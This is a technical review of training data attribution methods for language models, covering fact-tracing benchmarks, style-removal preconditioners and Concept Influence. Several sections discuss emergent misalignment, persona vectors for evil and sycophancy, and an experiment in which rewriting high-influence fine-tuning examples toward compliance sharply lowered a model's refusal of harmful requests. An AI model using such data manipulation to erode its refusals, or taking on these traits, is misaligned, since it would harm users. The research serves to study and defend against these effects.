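In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to build a fact-tracing test that gave word matching less of an advantage. They mainly swapped answers, though they describe their approach as paraphrasing. They chose 20 entities and replaced the answer in half of the training examples about each, so that "Microsoft" became "Google", for instance. In an example about caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, they changed the country of origin from Italy to Canada. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes made the same swaps when answering new questions, and the task was to trace these answers to the altered examples.

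As a group, the altered examples clearly caused the swaps. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the held-out questions with this training and 1.9% without it. The table shows what share of the sources each method found in its top 50 results, and how often the model still gave the swapped answer after the researchers deleted the ten top-ranked examples for each entity and retrained.

| Method | Pythia-1B: sources found | Pythia-1B: swaps after deletion | Llama-3.1-8B: sources found | Llama-3.1-8B: swaps after deletion |
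|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31% | 17.9% | 31% | 27.3% |
| Hidden states | 38% | 13.3% | 63% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 47% | 17.0% | 23% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 49% | 12.7% | 63% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 50% | 12.4% | 49% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 47% | 15.5% | – | – |

Jiao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that attribution methods consistently did better than the simple baselines. On the larger model, the gradient dot product did worse than BM25 on both measures, and hidden states found as many sources as the best gradient method. The swap also leaves one obvious surface match, because the query and its sources share the new answer. Akyürek and colleagues had already noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve texts with the same answer as the query.

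On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states and gradient cosine found the same share of the sources. Deleting the examples chosen by gradient cosine nearly eliminated the swapped answers, but a fifth remained after deleting those chosen by hidden states. Some sources could matter much more than others, or the difference could be noise from training, since the averages come from repeated answers rather than repeated retraining.

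The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. The researchers tested only questions for which the original model had given the swapped answer every time, so the rate before deletion was 100% by selection. Even the least effective deletion lowered it to about a third. The researchers report no results for deleting random examples, so it is unclear how much the rate would have fallen after any retraining.

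They also adapted the earlier benchmark of real facts, where word matching works well. With Pythia-1B, BM25 ranked 78% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while LESS ranked 17% there. But after they deleted each method's choices and retrained the model, it still got 49.3% of the facts right without BM25's choices and only 36.7% without LESS's. With Llama-3.1-8B, LESS found under 4% of the supporting texts and BM25 found 87%, yet deleting LESS's choices again lowered accuracy more, to 29.3% compared with 39.3% for BM25.

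Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that LESS identifies texts that influence the model even when they don't state the fact. This is plausible and agrees with the tail-patch results. But LESS may instead have selected examples that taught the model to fill in blanks in general, in which case deleting them would have lowered accuracy on every fact. Testing the retrained models on facts outside the query set would help distinguish these two explanations.

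### Safe examples that look unsafe

The same benchmark includes a test in which the surface features of an example conflict with its content. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and used attribution to look for them. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe conversation ranks above every safe one, and below 0.01 for a random ranking. They then added about 100 conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

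The refusals lowered every attribution method's average score. LESS fell from 0.695 to 0.481 on Llama-3.2-1B, and EK-FAC fell from 0.571 to 0.313 on Pythia-1B. The score for hidden states on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.989 to 0.585, so the near-perfect result in the first version depended on the absence of look-alikes. Wildguard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

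A refusal and an unsafe reply may answer very similar requests, but they should teach a model opposite things. If an attribution score predicts that training on a refusal makes unsafe replies more likely, the score is probably wrong. Confirming this would require retraining the model with and without the refusals, because refusals might also teach it something that unsafe replies depend on, such as the topic's vocabulary.

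The retraining results for the version without refusals show that such tests can be noisy. After the researchers removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, Llama-3.1-8B gave fully unsafe replies to 22.7% of requests from one dataset. A model trained with none of the unsafe conversations did so for 32.0%. Removing some of the unsafe data should not work better than removing all of it, so differences of around ten percentage points may be noise here.

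### Agreement between families of methods

If attribution methods all recovered the same causes, they would rank training texts similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: four based on gradients, three on the model's internal states, two on text embeddings and three on word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, which covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and the facts from *DATE-LM*. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training texts.

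Agreement between families was low and fairly stable across models and datasets. For example, the rank correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of texts and fitted a simple classifier to the differences in score. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

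Some methods, including plain gradients and gradients corrected for curvature, had high accuracy on pairs but a rank correlation close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods agree on the relative importance of texts without agreeing on the whole ranking, and that this may be why different methods often do similarly well in practice. But agreement on random pairs is nearly the same thing as agreement on the whole ranking. If two methods put a share p of all pairs in the same order, without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is 2p − 1, so a p of 0.75 gives a correlation of 0.5.

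The two measures can diverge because the classifier can reverse a ranking. If one method ranks every pair in the opposite order to another, the classifier learns this and is always right, although the correlation is −1. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the order was reversed for a good share of the queries. Anyone replacing a method with one that needs less compute would need to know when to reverse the new method's ranking.

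Schoenegger and Roth also examined 60 cases by hand, comparing the texts that different methods ranked as most similar to a given example. BM25 often matched repeated templates, such as instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Gradients and embeddings more often matched texts with a similar structure or type of response, even if they shared few keywords. In some cases they grouped safety refusals with statements about the date a model's knowledge ends. Their topics are unrelated, but neither kind of text solves a task for the user.

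The experiments included no retraining, so they can't show which family of methods is right. The results do rule out using word overlap or embeddings as a reliable substitute for gradient scores, for example to filter a large dataset before computing gradients.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

Some researchers doubt that influence functions are useful for language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks and that comparing hidden states worked better. They attribute the poor performance to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and changes in a model's parameters not necessarily corresponding to changes in its behaviour. The third problem would remain even if the change in parameters were estimated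 exactly.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, start from this and other evidence that deleting influential examples or giving them more weight has little advantage over doing the same to random ones. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query was the average log-likelihood of short refusals to 300 such questions. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples.

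If the scores were accurate, deleting the highest-scoring examples would make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight would make it abstain more. The lowest-scoring examples would have the opposite effects. When Luo and colleagues retrained the models, the effects were unstable, were not reliably larger than those of random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples did not help.

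They then left the instructions in the selected examples unchanged and replaced the responses with stock refusals. This had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
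| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with statements of compliance made the models abstain less. The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. OLMo2-7B, trained on the original data, scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Rewriting the examples with the highest attribution scores to express compliance lowered its HarmBench score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. Deleting the examples with the highest attribution scores lowered it only to 0.825, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806.

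The rewriting results do not test what an influence function predicts, because a new response has a new gradient. They show that the method found good places to put a refusal, which is not very surprising, since many of the selected instructions were requests nobody could answer, such as one for a fictional character's social security number.

On OLMo2-1B, influence functions selected better examples for rewriting than TRAK, gradient similarity, loss and several other methods. But the comparison did not include BM25 or text embeddings, so it does not rule out that resemblance alone explains the result. A search for instructions that look like unanswerable questions might have worked just as well.

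The size of a score also seems to have been more reliable than its sign. Rewriting was effective at both ends of the ranking, and choosing examples by absolute score worked nearly as well as using the sign. Gemma3-4B's 1,600 lowest-scoring examples overlapped by 12.5% to 15.2% with the highest-scoring examples of the other three models, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. A fair number of examples were therefore scored as relevant for two models but as encouraging abstention in only one of them. Some of these differences may be real, since the models had different pretraining, but noisy estimates would also produce them.

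The failed deletions are more relevant to the accuracy of influence functions, because the scores are supposed to predict the effects of deletion. But Luo and colleagues measured how often the models abstained, while the scores predict the log-likelihood of particular refusals. Either the log-likelihood did not change as predicted, which would mean the estimate was wrong, or it did change but the models abstained just as often, which would mean the query was a poor measure of abstention. The effects of small deletions on loss are not inherently unpredictable, since MAGIC predicts them almost perfectly when the rest of the training run is fixed.

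### Bad estimates and badly chosen queries

An experiment can show that an influence score is wrong only by measuring roughly what the score predicts. By that standard, TRAK's result in the tail-patch test is the clearest failure. The deletions of Luo and colleagues and the high-ranking refusals in *DATE-LM* probably involve bad estimates too, but the experiments leave other explanations open. BM25's lead in finding facts, TrackStar's lead in the tail-patch test and the low agreement between families don't show that any influence scores are wrong. All three would occur if the methods estimated both resemblance and influence correctly, but the texts that resemble an output were often not the ones that influence it.

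The best evidence that the choice of query matters comes from a small variation on the search for unsafe conversations. As queries, Jiao and colleagues normally used reference answers from the same datasets as the hidden conversations. When they instead used unsafe replies that Pythia-1B had given, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another. Four other gradient methods also fell to about the level of a random ranking on both. The training examples and methods were the same, so the change of query must account for the difference.

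Jiao and colleagues think that the model's own replies produce noisy gradients. Another possibility is that the reference answers had the same style as the hidden conversations, and the methods were matching each dataset's style. In either case, the high scores overstate how well attribution would work after a real incident, when a researcher usually has only the model's own reply to start from.

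## Removing an unwanted feature from the score

Sometimes a researcher knows in advance which feature the scores should ignore. For example, the queries may be multiple-choice questions while the training texts are ordinary prose, or the same few garbled texts may rank highest for every query. The researcher can then scale the feature down, subtract it, project it out of the gradients, or rewrite the query without it. Some of these corrections better estimate the effect of leaving a text out of training, while others estimate a different quantity.

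### Dividing by the size of the gradient

Unit normalisation divides each gradient by its length, so that a text can no longer rank highly just because its gradient is long. Chang and colleagues tested this with facts as queries and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates. Normalisation raised the mean reciprocal rank of the first sentence stating the fact from 0.064, with plain dot products, to 0.266. In a search of the whole pretraining corpus, where the gradients already had the optimiser's correction, it rose from 0.003 to 0.252. Without normalisation, long, irrelevant texts often ranked highest in that search.

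Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, derive a similar correction from a question about influence. If one may change the model only by a small fixed amount, which training example should one reweight to change the loss on the query as much as possible? Let I be the example's influence on the query and g its gradient. Changing its weight by ε moves the parameters a distance of |ε|‖H⁻¹g‖ and changes the loss on the query by |ε||I|. If the parameters may move by at most δ, then |ε| can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹g‖, and the loss can change by at most δ|I|/‖H⁻¹g‖. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends on

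θ-relative influence = I / ‖H⁻¹g‖

This is proportional to the cosine between the query's gradient and the change in parameters that the example causes. A second version limits how much the model's predictions may change, instead of its parameters. The divisor is then the square root of the example's influence on itself:

ℓ-relative influence = I / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)

For this version, Barshan and colleagues replace H with the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a language model's usual loss. TrackStar combines a curvature correction with unit normalisation, which gives an equivalent score.

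Both versions stop a few outliers from dominating. Barshan and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. With ordinary influence functions, the lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. With RelatIF, the lists contained about 26,500 different images, and the average probability was about 0.92.

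However, dividing by size changes what the score predicts. For 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the training image that each method ranked first and retrained a simple classifier with the same seed:

| Method | Change in loss on the query | Change in parameters | Change in losses on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
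| ℓ-relative | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Most similar image | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The ordinary influence function found the images with the largest average effect on the query, as expected, although standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003 make its lead uncertain. RelatIF found images with nearly the same effect on the query and about a tenth of the effect on everything else. Someone explaining one prediction may prefer RelatIF's images, but someone looking for bad data would want to see the outlier that shifts hundreds of predictions. Barshan and colleagues accept that a user looking for bad data may need the lists from both methods.

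RelatIF's results also look more like the query. For the surname "Vasyukov", which a classifier correctly labelled as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai". RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Haryukov" and other names ending in "kov". That ending may well be why the model recognises the name as Russian, so the surface match could be a real cause. But if a user finds the second list more convincing, that isn't evidence that it is more accurate. Correcting for gradient size can make visible resemblance, another unwanted feature, more prominent.

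In the language model of Chang and colleagues, normalisation made the results look better and also made the top-ranked texts more influential. A training step on one of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.65 percentage points when the ranking used normalisation and 0.35 when it didn't. Chang and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because normalisation penalises texts that change the model a lot, and those might be expected to change the answer a lot too. They conclude that normalisation removes noise. Another possible reason is that the optimiser limits the size of each update.

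EleutherAI's *Gradient Preprocessing*, part of the documentation for the Bergson library, recommends the cosine when gradients differ in length for reasons such as token count, and the dot product when a larger gradient indicates greater relevance. Suppose a poisoned text has the gradient (2, 2) and a mild remark on the same subject has (0.02, 0.02). Under plain gradient descent, a step on the poisoned text moves the model 100 times as far, but both texts have the same cosine with any query, so the cosine can't help a researcher tell which one caused some damage.

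Normalisation also doesn't help when repetition makes a text's gradient point the wrong way. When asked for the language of "Présent", the 8-billion-parameter model answered "English" instead of French. TrackStar's third-ranked text for this answer was a web page that repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Repeating a sentence lengthens its gradient without turning it much, so the page's overall gradient still points towards "English" after normalisation. Chang and colleagues suspect that many loosely relevant repetitions add up to a high score in this way, but they note that such a page may really have made the model more likely to answer "English".

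### Subtracting the base model's score

A fine-tuned model inherits much of its behaviour from the base model it started from. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, try to separate the two by subtraction. Their method, DDA, computes gradient dot products at the end of each epoch of fine-tuning and averages them, which they call denoising. It then subtracts the score that the same text would get from the base model, which they call debiasing:

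score = average over epochs of the score at θᵢ − score at the base model θ₀

Wu and colleagues planted errors in a dataset of news summaries, for instance by changing "England" to "China" in about half of the summaries that mentioned England. They then tested whether DDA could trace a fine-tuned model's "China" errors to the altered summaries. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.93 for the full method, 0.85 without the averaging, and 0.68 without subtracting the base model's scores. BM25, which matches words, scored 0.78, better than the gradient scores without the subtraction.

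The subtraction could reduce surface bias. If two texts have similar gradients before fine-tuning only because they share a format, that similarity appears in both terms and partly cancels. But Wu and colleagues designed the subtraction to correct for incomplete training and did not test whether it changes the effect of style on the score. The resulting score is also hard to interpret as an estimate of the effect of leaving a text out of training. DDA subtracts the base model's score, whereas TracIn would add it because it describes the first step of fine-tuning. The experiment measured only how well DDA found the planted summaries and did not retrain the model without them.

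### Preconditioning against a common style

The inverse Hessian is the standard example of a *preconditioner*, a matrix that multiplies gradients before they are compared. An alternative that takes less computation is to divide by the *second moment* of the training gradients along each direction, which is the average of their squares. Similarity then adds less to a text's score in directions where many training texts have large gradients.

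In the example with two directions, style and content, the query's gradient was (3, 1). Text A, in the same style but about another fact, had (3, 0), and text B, which stated the same fact in slang, had (0, 2). The preconditioned score is the product of the style entries divided by the second moment of style, plus the same calculation for content. The gradients and the figures below are invented to illustrate how the correction works.

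| Correction | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2 |
| Second moments 9 (style) and 1 (content) | 1 | 2 |
| Second moments 0.45 (style) and 1 (content) | 20 | 2 |
| Style direction projected out | 0 | 2 |

If the style is common in the training data, its second moment is large, so B moves ahead of A. This correction also makes the estimate more accurate, because leaving out one of thousands of texts in the same style would change little.

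If the style is rare, the same formula more than doubles A's score. The higher score may be accurate if the model learned the style largely from A, but it makes the ranking worse for a researcher who wants to know where the fact came from. Projection instead sets the style component to zero however common the style is. The resulting score estimates only the effect on the part of the query that remains, not the effect on the loss for the whole query.

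Damping can undo the correction. Adding 2 to both second moments in the common-style case gives A a score of 9/11 (about 0.82) and B a score of 2/3 (about 0.67), so A ranks first again. Anyone using a preconditioner to suppress style therefore has to check that the style direction's second moment is large compared with the damping.

Second moments can also be computed from the queries. If all the queries have the same unusual style, their gradients share a large style component, even if that style is rare in the training text. Suppose the query moments are 9 for style and 1 for content, while the training moments are 0.45 and 1. A mixture with 90% weight on the queries has a style moment of about 8.1. A's score falls from 20 to about 1.1, and B again ranks first with 2.

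TrackStar's mixed matrix suppresses the template of its factual questions. Chang and colleagues chose the mixing weight so that it suppressed roughly the 1,000 strongest task-specific directions out of 65,536. Compared with a matrix from training texts alone, the mixture was considerably better at finding texts that state the fact, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. It was only slightly better at finding texts that make the answer more likely, with the average effect of a training step on a top-ranked text rising from 0.87 to 0.90 percentage points.

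By comparison, the choice between ordinary preconditioners made little difference in these tests. With normalised gradients, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.300 using the optimiser's per-parameter correction, 0.290 using the second-moment matrix from the training texts, and 0.295 using both.

Query moments suppress whatever the queries have in common, which can include more than the template. If a researcher collects 50 cruel replies to find out where a model's cruelty came from, the replies share both cruelty and format, and a preconditioner computed from them could shrink both. The method suits sets of queries that share an irrelevant form but differ in the content of interest, such as thousands of factual questions about different people and places.

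### A test with pirates and Shakespeare

EleutherAI, the research group behind Bergson, built an experiment to compare ways of ignoring style. *Preconditioner/loss comparison for removing unwanted signals* (davidoj, 2026), a contribution to the library's code, gives the aim as attributing "semantic" but not "style" information. EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs* describes the design. A language model rewrites simple facts, such as where a person works, in the style of Shakespeare or of a pirate. Each fact appears in the training set in only one style, with 95% in Shakespearean style and 5% in pirate style. Each query asks about a fact in the opposite style, so every training text that matches the query's style states the wrong fact.

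Semantic accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked text states the right fact, and top-five recall is the share for which at least one of the first five texts does. Style leakage is the share for which the top-ranked text is in the minority style. For pirate queries, high leakage means low accuracy, but accuracy can also be low when leakage is low, because the top text may be a Shakespearean sentence about somebody else. A random ranking would have only about 5% leakage and almost no correct answers, so leakage is informative only alongside accuracy.

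The baseline is the plain cosine between gradients, which EleutherAI expects to fail because style dominates. The experiment also includes Shakespearean-style queries about facts that the training set states in the same style, to show how well attribution could do when the styles match. Another control uses the original, unstyled sentences as queries.

The other strategies try to recover the right fact in these ways:

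- **Training second moments.** This is the usual approximation to an influence function. Pirate style is rare in the training set, so by the reasoning in the two-direction example this correction might make the bias worse for pirate queries.
- **Query second moments, alone or mixed with training ones.** If pirate language shifts all the queries' gradients in a similar direction, this preconditioner shrinks that direction.
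- **Difference between the average styles.** One subtracts the average Shakespearean gradient from the average pirate gradient and builds a preconditioner from the resulting direction d, using the matrix ddᵀ + λI. Its inverse shrinks the component along d by a factor of λ/(λ + ‖d‖²) relative to the others. With ‖d‖² = 9 and λ = 0.1, about 1% of that component remains, which is close to a projection.
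- **Principal components of style differences.** For each of many facts, one takes the difference between the gradients of its two versions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences are largest. The method removes the first few directions completely, then applies the training second moments. It can capture several aspects of style, such as vocabulary and word order, where the difference in averages gives only one direction.
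- **Summed queries.** Adding the gradients of a fact's pirate and Shakespearean versions should cancel the components in which the styles are opposed. Anything that both styles share, such as archaic wording, would add up instead. The sum also includes the fact in the style of the training text, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice, and EleutherAI lists this strategy among the controls.
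- **Questions with masked gradients.** One rewrites the query as a plain question with a short answer, for example "Where does Paul Tilmouth work? Siemens", and drops the gradients of everything up to the question mark. Only the answer counts.

According to the walkthrough, the last strategy combined with the training second moments gave the best results "by a significant margin". It gives no accuracies for this or any other strategy, though EleutherAI has published the code and data for the experiment. The paper by Quirke and colleagues on the library doesn't report the experiment. Without figures, readers can't tell whether masking makes accuracy nearly as high as it is for queries without a style mismatch or only beats poor alternatives.

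Masking plausibly works best here because it discards most of the tokens that carry style before computing anything, whereas the other strategies have to find style in the gradients and separate it from content. But the strategy also rewrites a pirate sentence as a plain question, which removes the pirate vocabulary even without masking. Comparing results for the unstyled sentences, the questions without masking and the questions with masking would show how much the rewriting and the masking each contribute.

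Masking also leaves some traces of form, because the gradient at the answer depends on the model's activations there, which depend on the question before it. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that gradients aligned by answer format even when the answers were single letters. In EleutherAI's experiment, a plain question doesn't closely resemble either training style, so the remaining traces probably do little harm.

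The results may not apply to TrackStar, because it computes the score differently. The walkthrough multiplies only the query's gradient by the inverse matrix, then takes the cosine with the unchanged training gradient. *Gradient Preprocessing* says that cosine scores require multiplying both gradients by H^(−1/2) before normalising them, which is what TrackStar does. In the two-direction example with the common style, the one-sided formula gives 0.32 for A and 0.95 for B. The two-sided formula gives 0.71 for both, because B's lead in the dot product came from its longer gradient. A preconditioner could therefore look effective in the style experiment and do less in TrackStar.

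All three measures also assume that the right result is the text with the same fact as the query. The experiment doesn't test this by deleting the top-ranked texts and retraining. For a query in pirate language, the loss on the whole sentence includes the pirate words, so deleting the pirate texts might well raise it more than deleting the one text that states the fact. If so, a method with high style leakage estimated the influence on that loss correctly, and a researcher who cared only about the fact would need different queries.

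### Causes in the removed direction

Masking works only when the behaviour of interest appears in a few identifiable tokens, such as an employer's name. Contempt, flattery or a tendency to give reckless advice may affect every word of a reply. For such traits, some researchers represent the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations instead of as a set of tokens.

Projection requires a good estimate of the feature's direction. The difference in averages needs only texts labelled by style, but if the pirate texts are also about different subjects, the estimate will include some of that difference. Pairs of texts with the same content in different styles work better because the content mostly cancels. However, someone has to write the pairs, and a language model that turns a sentence into pirate talk may also make it ruder or drop a detail.

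In the two-direction example, suppose the rewritten texts differed from the originals as much in content as in style, so that the estimated style direction was (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Removing it changes the query from (3, 1) to (1, −1), A from (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5), and B from (0, 2) to (−1, 1). A then scores 3 and B scores −2, so the text that states the fact appears to work against it. This error is extreme, but a much smaller one would also remove some of the content.

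Removing a feature's direction can hide the cause of a mistake, even when the direction is estimated perfectly. In Bacha and George's experiment with sheep and cows, the red square in the training pictures caused the classifier's mistakes. A researcher who thought the square was irrelevant and projected its direction out of the gradients would have lowered the scores of the pictures that needed fixing.

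One precaution is to compute the scores with and without the correction and look at the texts whose rank changes most. Retraining the model first without those texts, and then with versions rewritten to leave out the feature, can show whether the correction hid a cause.

Except for those that treat anything common as unwanted, these methods require the researcher to identify the unwanted feature first. Once the researcher removes it, the next-largest similarity determines the ranking, and that may be another surface feature, such as length or layout. Removing features until the ranked list looks sensible is risky, because a subtle cause is by definition hard to see in any single text.

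## Tracing a concept instead of a single text

If a researcher can find a direction in a model's activations that represents cruelty, they can use the strength of activation along that direction as the query, instead of the loss on a particular text. Each training text then gets a score for its effect on the trait rather than on the wording of one reply.

### Finding a concept direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector of activations a. A *concept direction* is a vector v of the same dimension, and the dot product v · a measures how strongly the activations express the concept.

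One way to find v is to train a *probe*, a linear classifier that separates activations for texts with the concept from activations for texts without it. A simpler way is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference in activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination this way. Adding a vector to the model's activations strengthened the trait and subtracting it weakened the trait, so these directions affect behaviour. Someone still has to define the trait in words. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", among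 other things.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds many directions at once without labelled texts. It is a small network that encodes activations a as a longer list of features z, then tries to reconstruct a from them:

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), â = W_d z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The version in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) minimises, apart from a small penalty on the size of b_e,

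‖â − a‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to represent each vector with only a few of them. Column i of W_d, scaled to length 1, is the direction of feature i. A researcher then has to work out what the feature stands for, usually by reading texts that activate it.

Tracing a direction to training data has some precedent. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) credits Konz and colleagues with tracing concept probes in an image classifier, such as one for snakes, to the training images responsible for them.

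### The formula for Concept Influence

*Concept Influence*, the method of Kowal and colleagues, changes one term of the ordinary influence function. Let a(q, θ) be the activations at a chosen layer when a model with parameters θ processes a query text q. The activation of the concept is

f_v(q, θ) = v · a(q, θ)

and its gradient replaces the gradient of the query's loss:

influence of z on the concept = −∇f_v(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

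A positive score means that more weight on z would activate the concept more strongly. Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of the score. They approximate the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, as for ordinary influence functions.

The formula still contains a query text. Kowal and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer a set of questions, used a language model to pick the answers that showed the trait most clearly, and averaged the gradients for the top few. The wording of those answers matters less than it would in an ordinary influence function, where the query's error signal depends on the answer's tokens. Concept Influence uses the same signal, v, at the chosen layer for every text.

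However, Concept Influence changes only the query's error signal. The score still depends on how similar the model's activations are for the query and the training text, so training texts formatted like the query could keep some of their advantage.

The choice of layer also matters, because parameters in later layers cannot change the activations at the chosen layer and so contribute nothing to the gradient of f_v. If a training text had changed the model's behaviour mainly through those later layers, Concept Influence would miss that effect. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for Llama 3.1 8B.

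### From gradients to a dot product

Two faster methods, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, follow from the same formula if one is willing to drop enough of it. Let J_q be the matrix of derivatives of the query's activations with respect to the parameters, J_z the same for the training text, and g_z the gradient of the training loss with respect to the training text's activations. By the chain rule, the score is

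−vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g_z

Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps:

1. **Replace H with the identity matrix.** The score becomes −vᵀ J_q J_zᵀ g_z. It no longer allows for other training texts that would resist the change or would have taught the model the same thing.
2. **Replace J_q J_zᵀ with the identity matrix.** The score becomes −v · g_z, and the query text disappears. This assumes that pushing the activations for the training text in some direction pushes them equally far for any other text.
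3. **Replace −g_z with a difference between two responses.** The vector −g_z is the direction in which a small change in activations would make the training response more likely. Its replacement is the activations for the training response y minus those for the response y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x. The score v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] is *Projection Difference*, which comes from *Persona Vectors*. It no longer depends on how likely the model already thought the training response was.
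4. **Leave out the model's own response.** The score v · a(x, y) is *Vector Filter*. It measures how strongly a text expresses the concept, whether or not the model would have written something similar anyway.

For example, suppose a training set contains a villain's speech with a projection of 6 onto the "evil" direction, and a spiteful answer to an ordinary question with a projection of 5. Vector Filter ranks the speech first. If the model itself would write a speech with a projection of 6 but an answer with a projection of 1, Projection Difference gives the training speech 0 and the training answer 4, because the model has more to learn from the answer.

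Kowal and colleagues describe the simpler scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation puts no limit on the errors from the second and third steps, so only retraining can show whether the scores work. The second step makes an especially strong assumption, that what a model learns from one text carries over to other texts, which is what attribution is supposed to estimate.

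The simpler methods, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, are about 8 and 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with Projection Difference, 57 with Vector Filter, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The times for the last two, which are gradient methods, exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. Projection Difference is slower than Vector Filter because the model has to generate its own response to every training prompt.

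### Emergent misalignment as a test

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Where is the Mind?* sets out one explanation, which is that moving the whole model along an existing "evil" direction lowers the training loss more easily than learning the narrow behaviour alone. Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because code with a security hole shares few words with advice to hurt someone.

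Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained conspiracy theories, dangerous medical advice, security holes or wrong solutions, depending on the subject. In one math problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. The researchers used each method to rank the examples by influence, removed the most or least influential ones, and retrained. A language model then judged how evil or sycophantic the retrained model's answers were.

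Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait scores in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixed set. With the code dataset, the model's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full set and about 10 after training on only the selected examples.

Concept Influence gave the best results for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B on all four datasets. The simpler methods beat ordinary influence functions for this trait when the data resembled the evaluation questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. This makes sense, because a wrong sum doesn't express malice and can only make a model malicious through its effect on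 the parameters, which Vector Filter ignores.

For sycophancy in the same model, Projection Difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helped.

The body of the paper reports that Concept Influence outperformed influence functions across all domains and traits, but the abstract claims only comparable performance, which is the safer reading. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because half of each dataset was harmless. A method could do well by separating bad examples from good ones, without identifying which bad examples mattered most.

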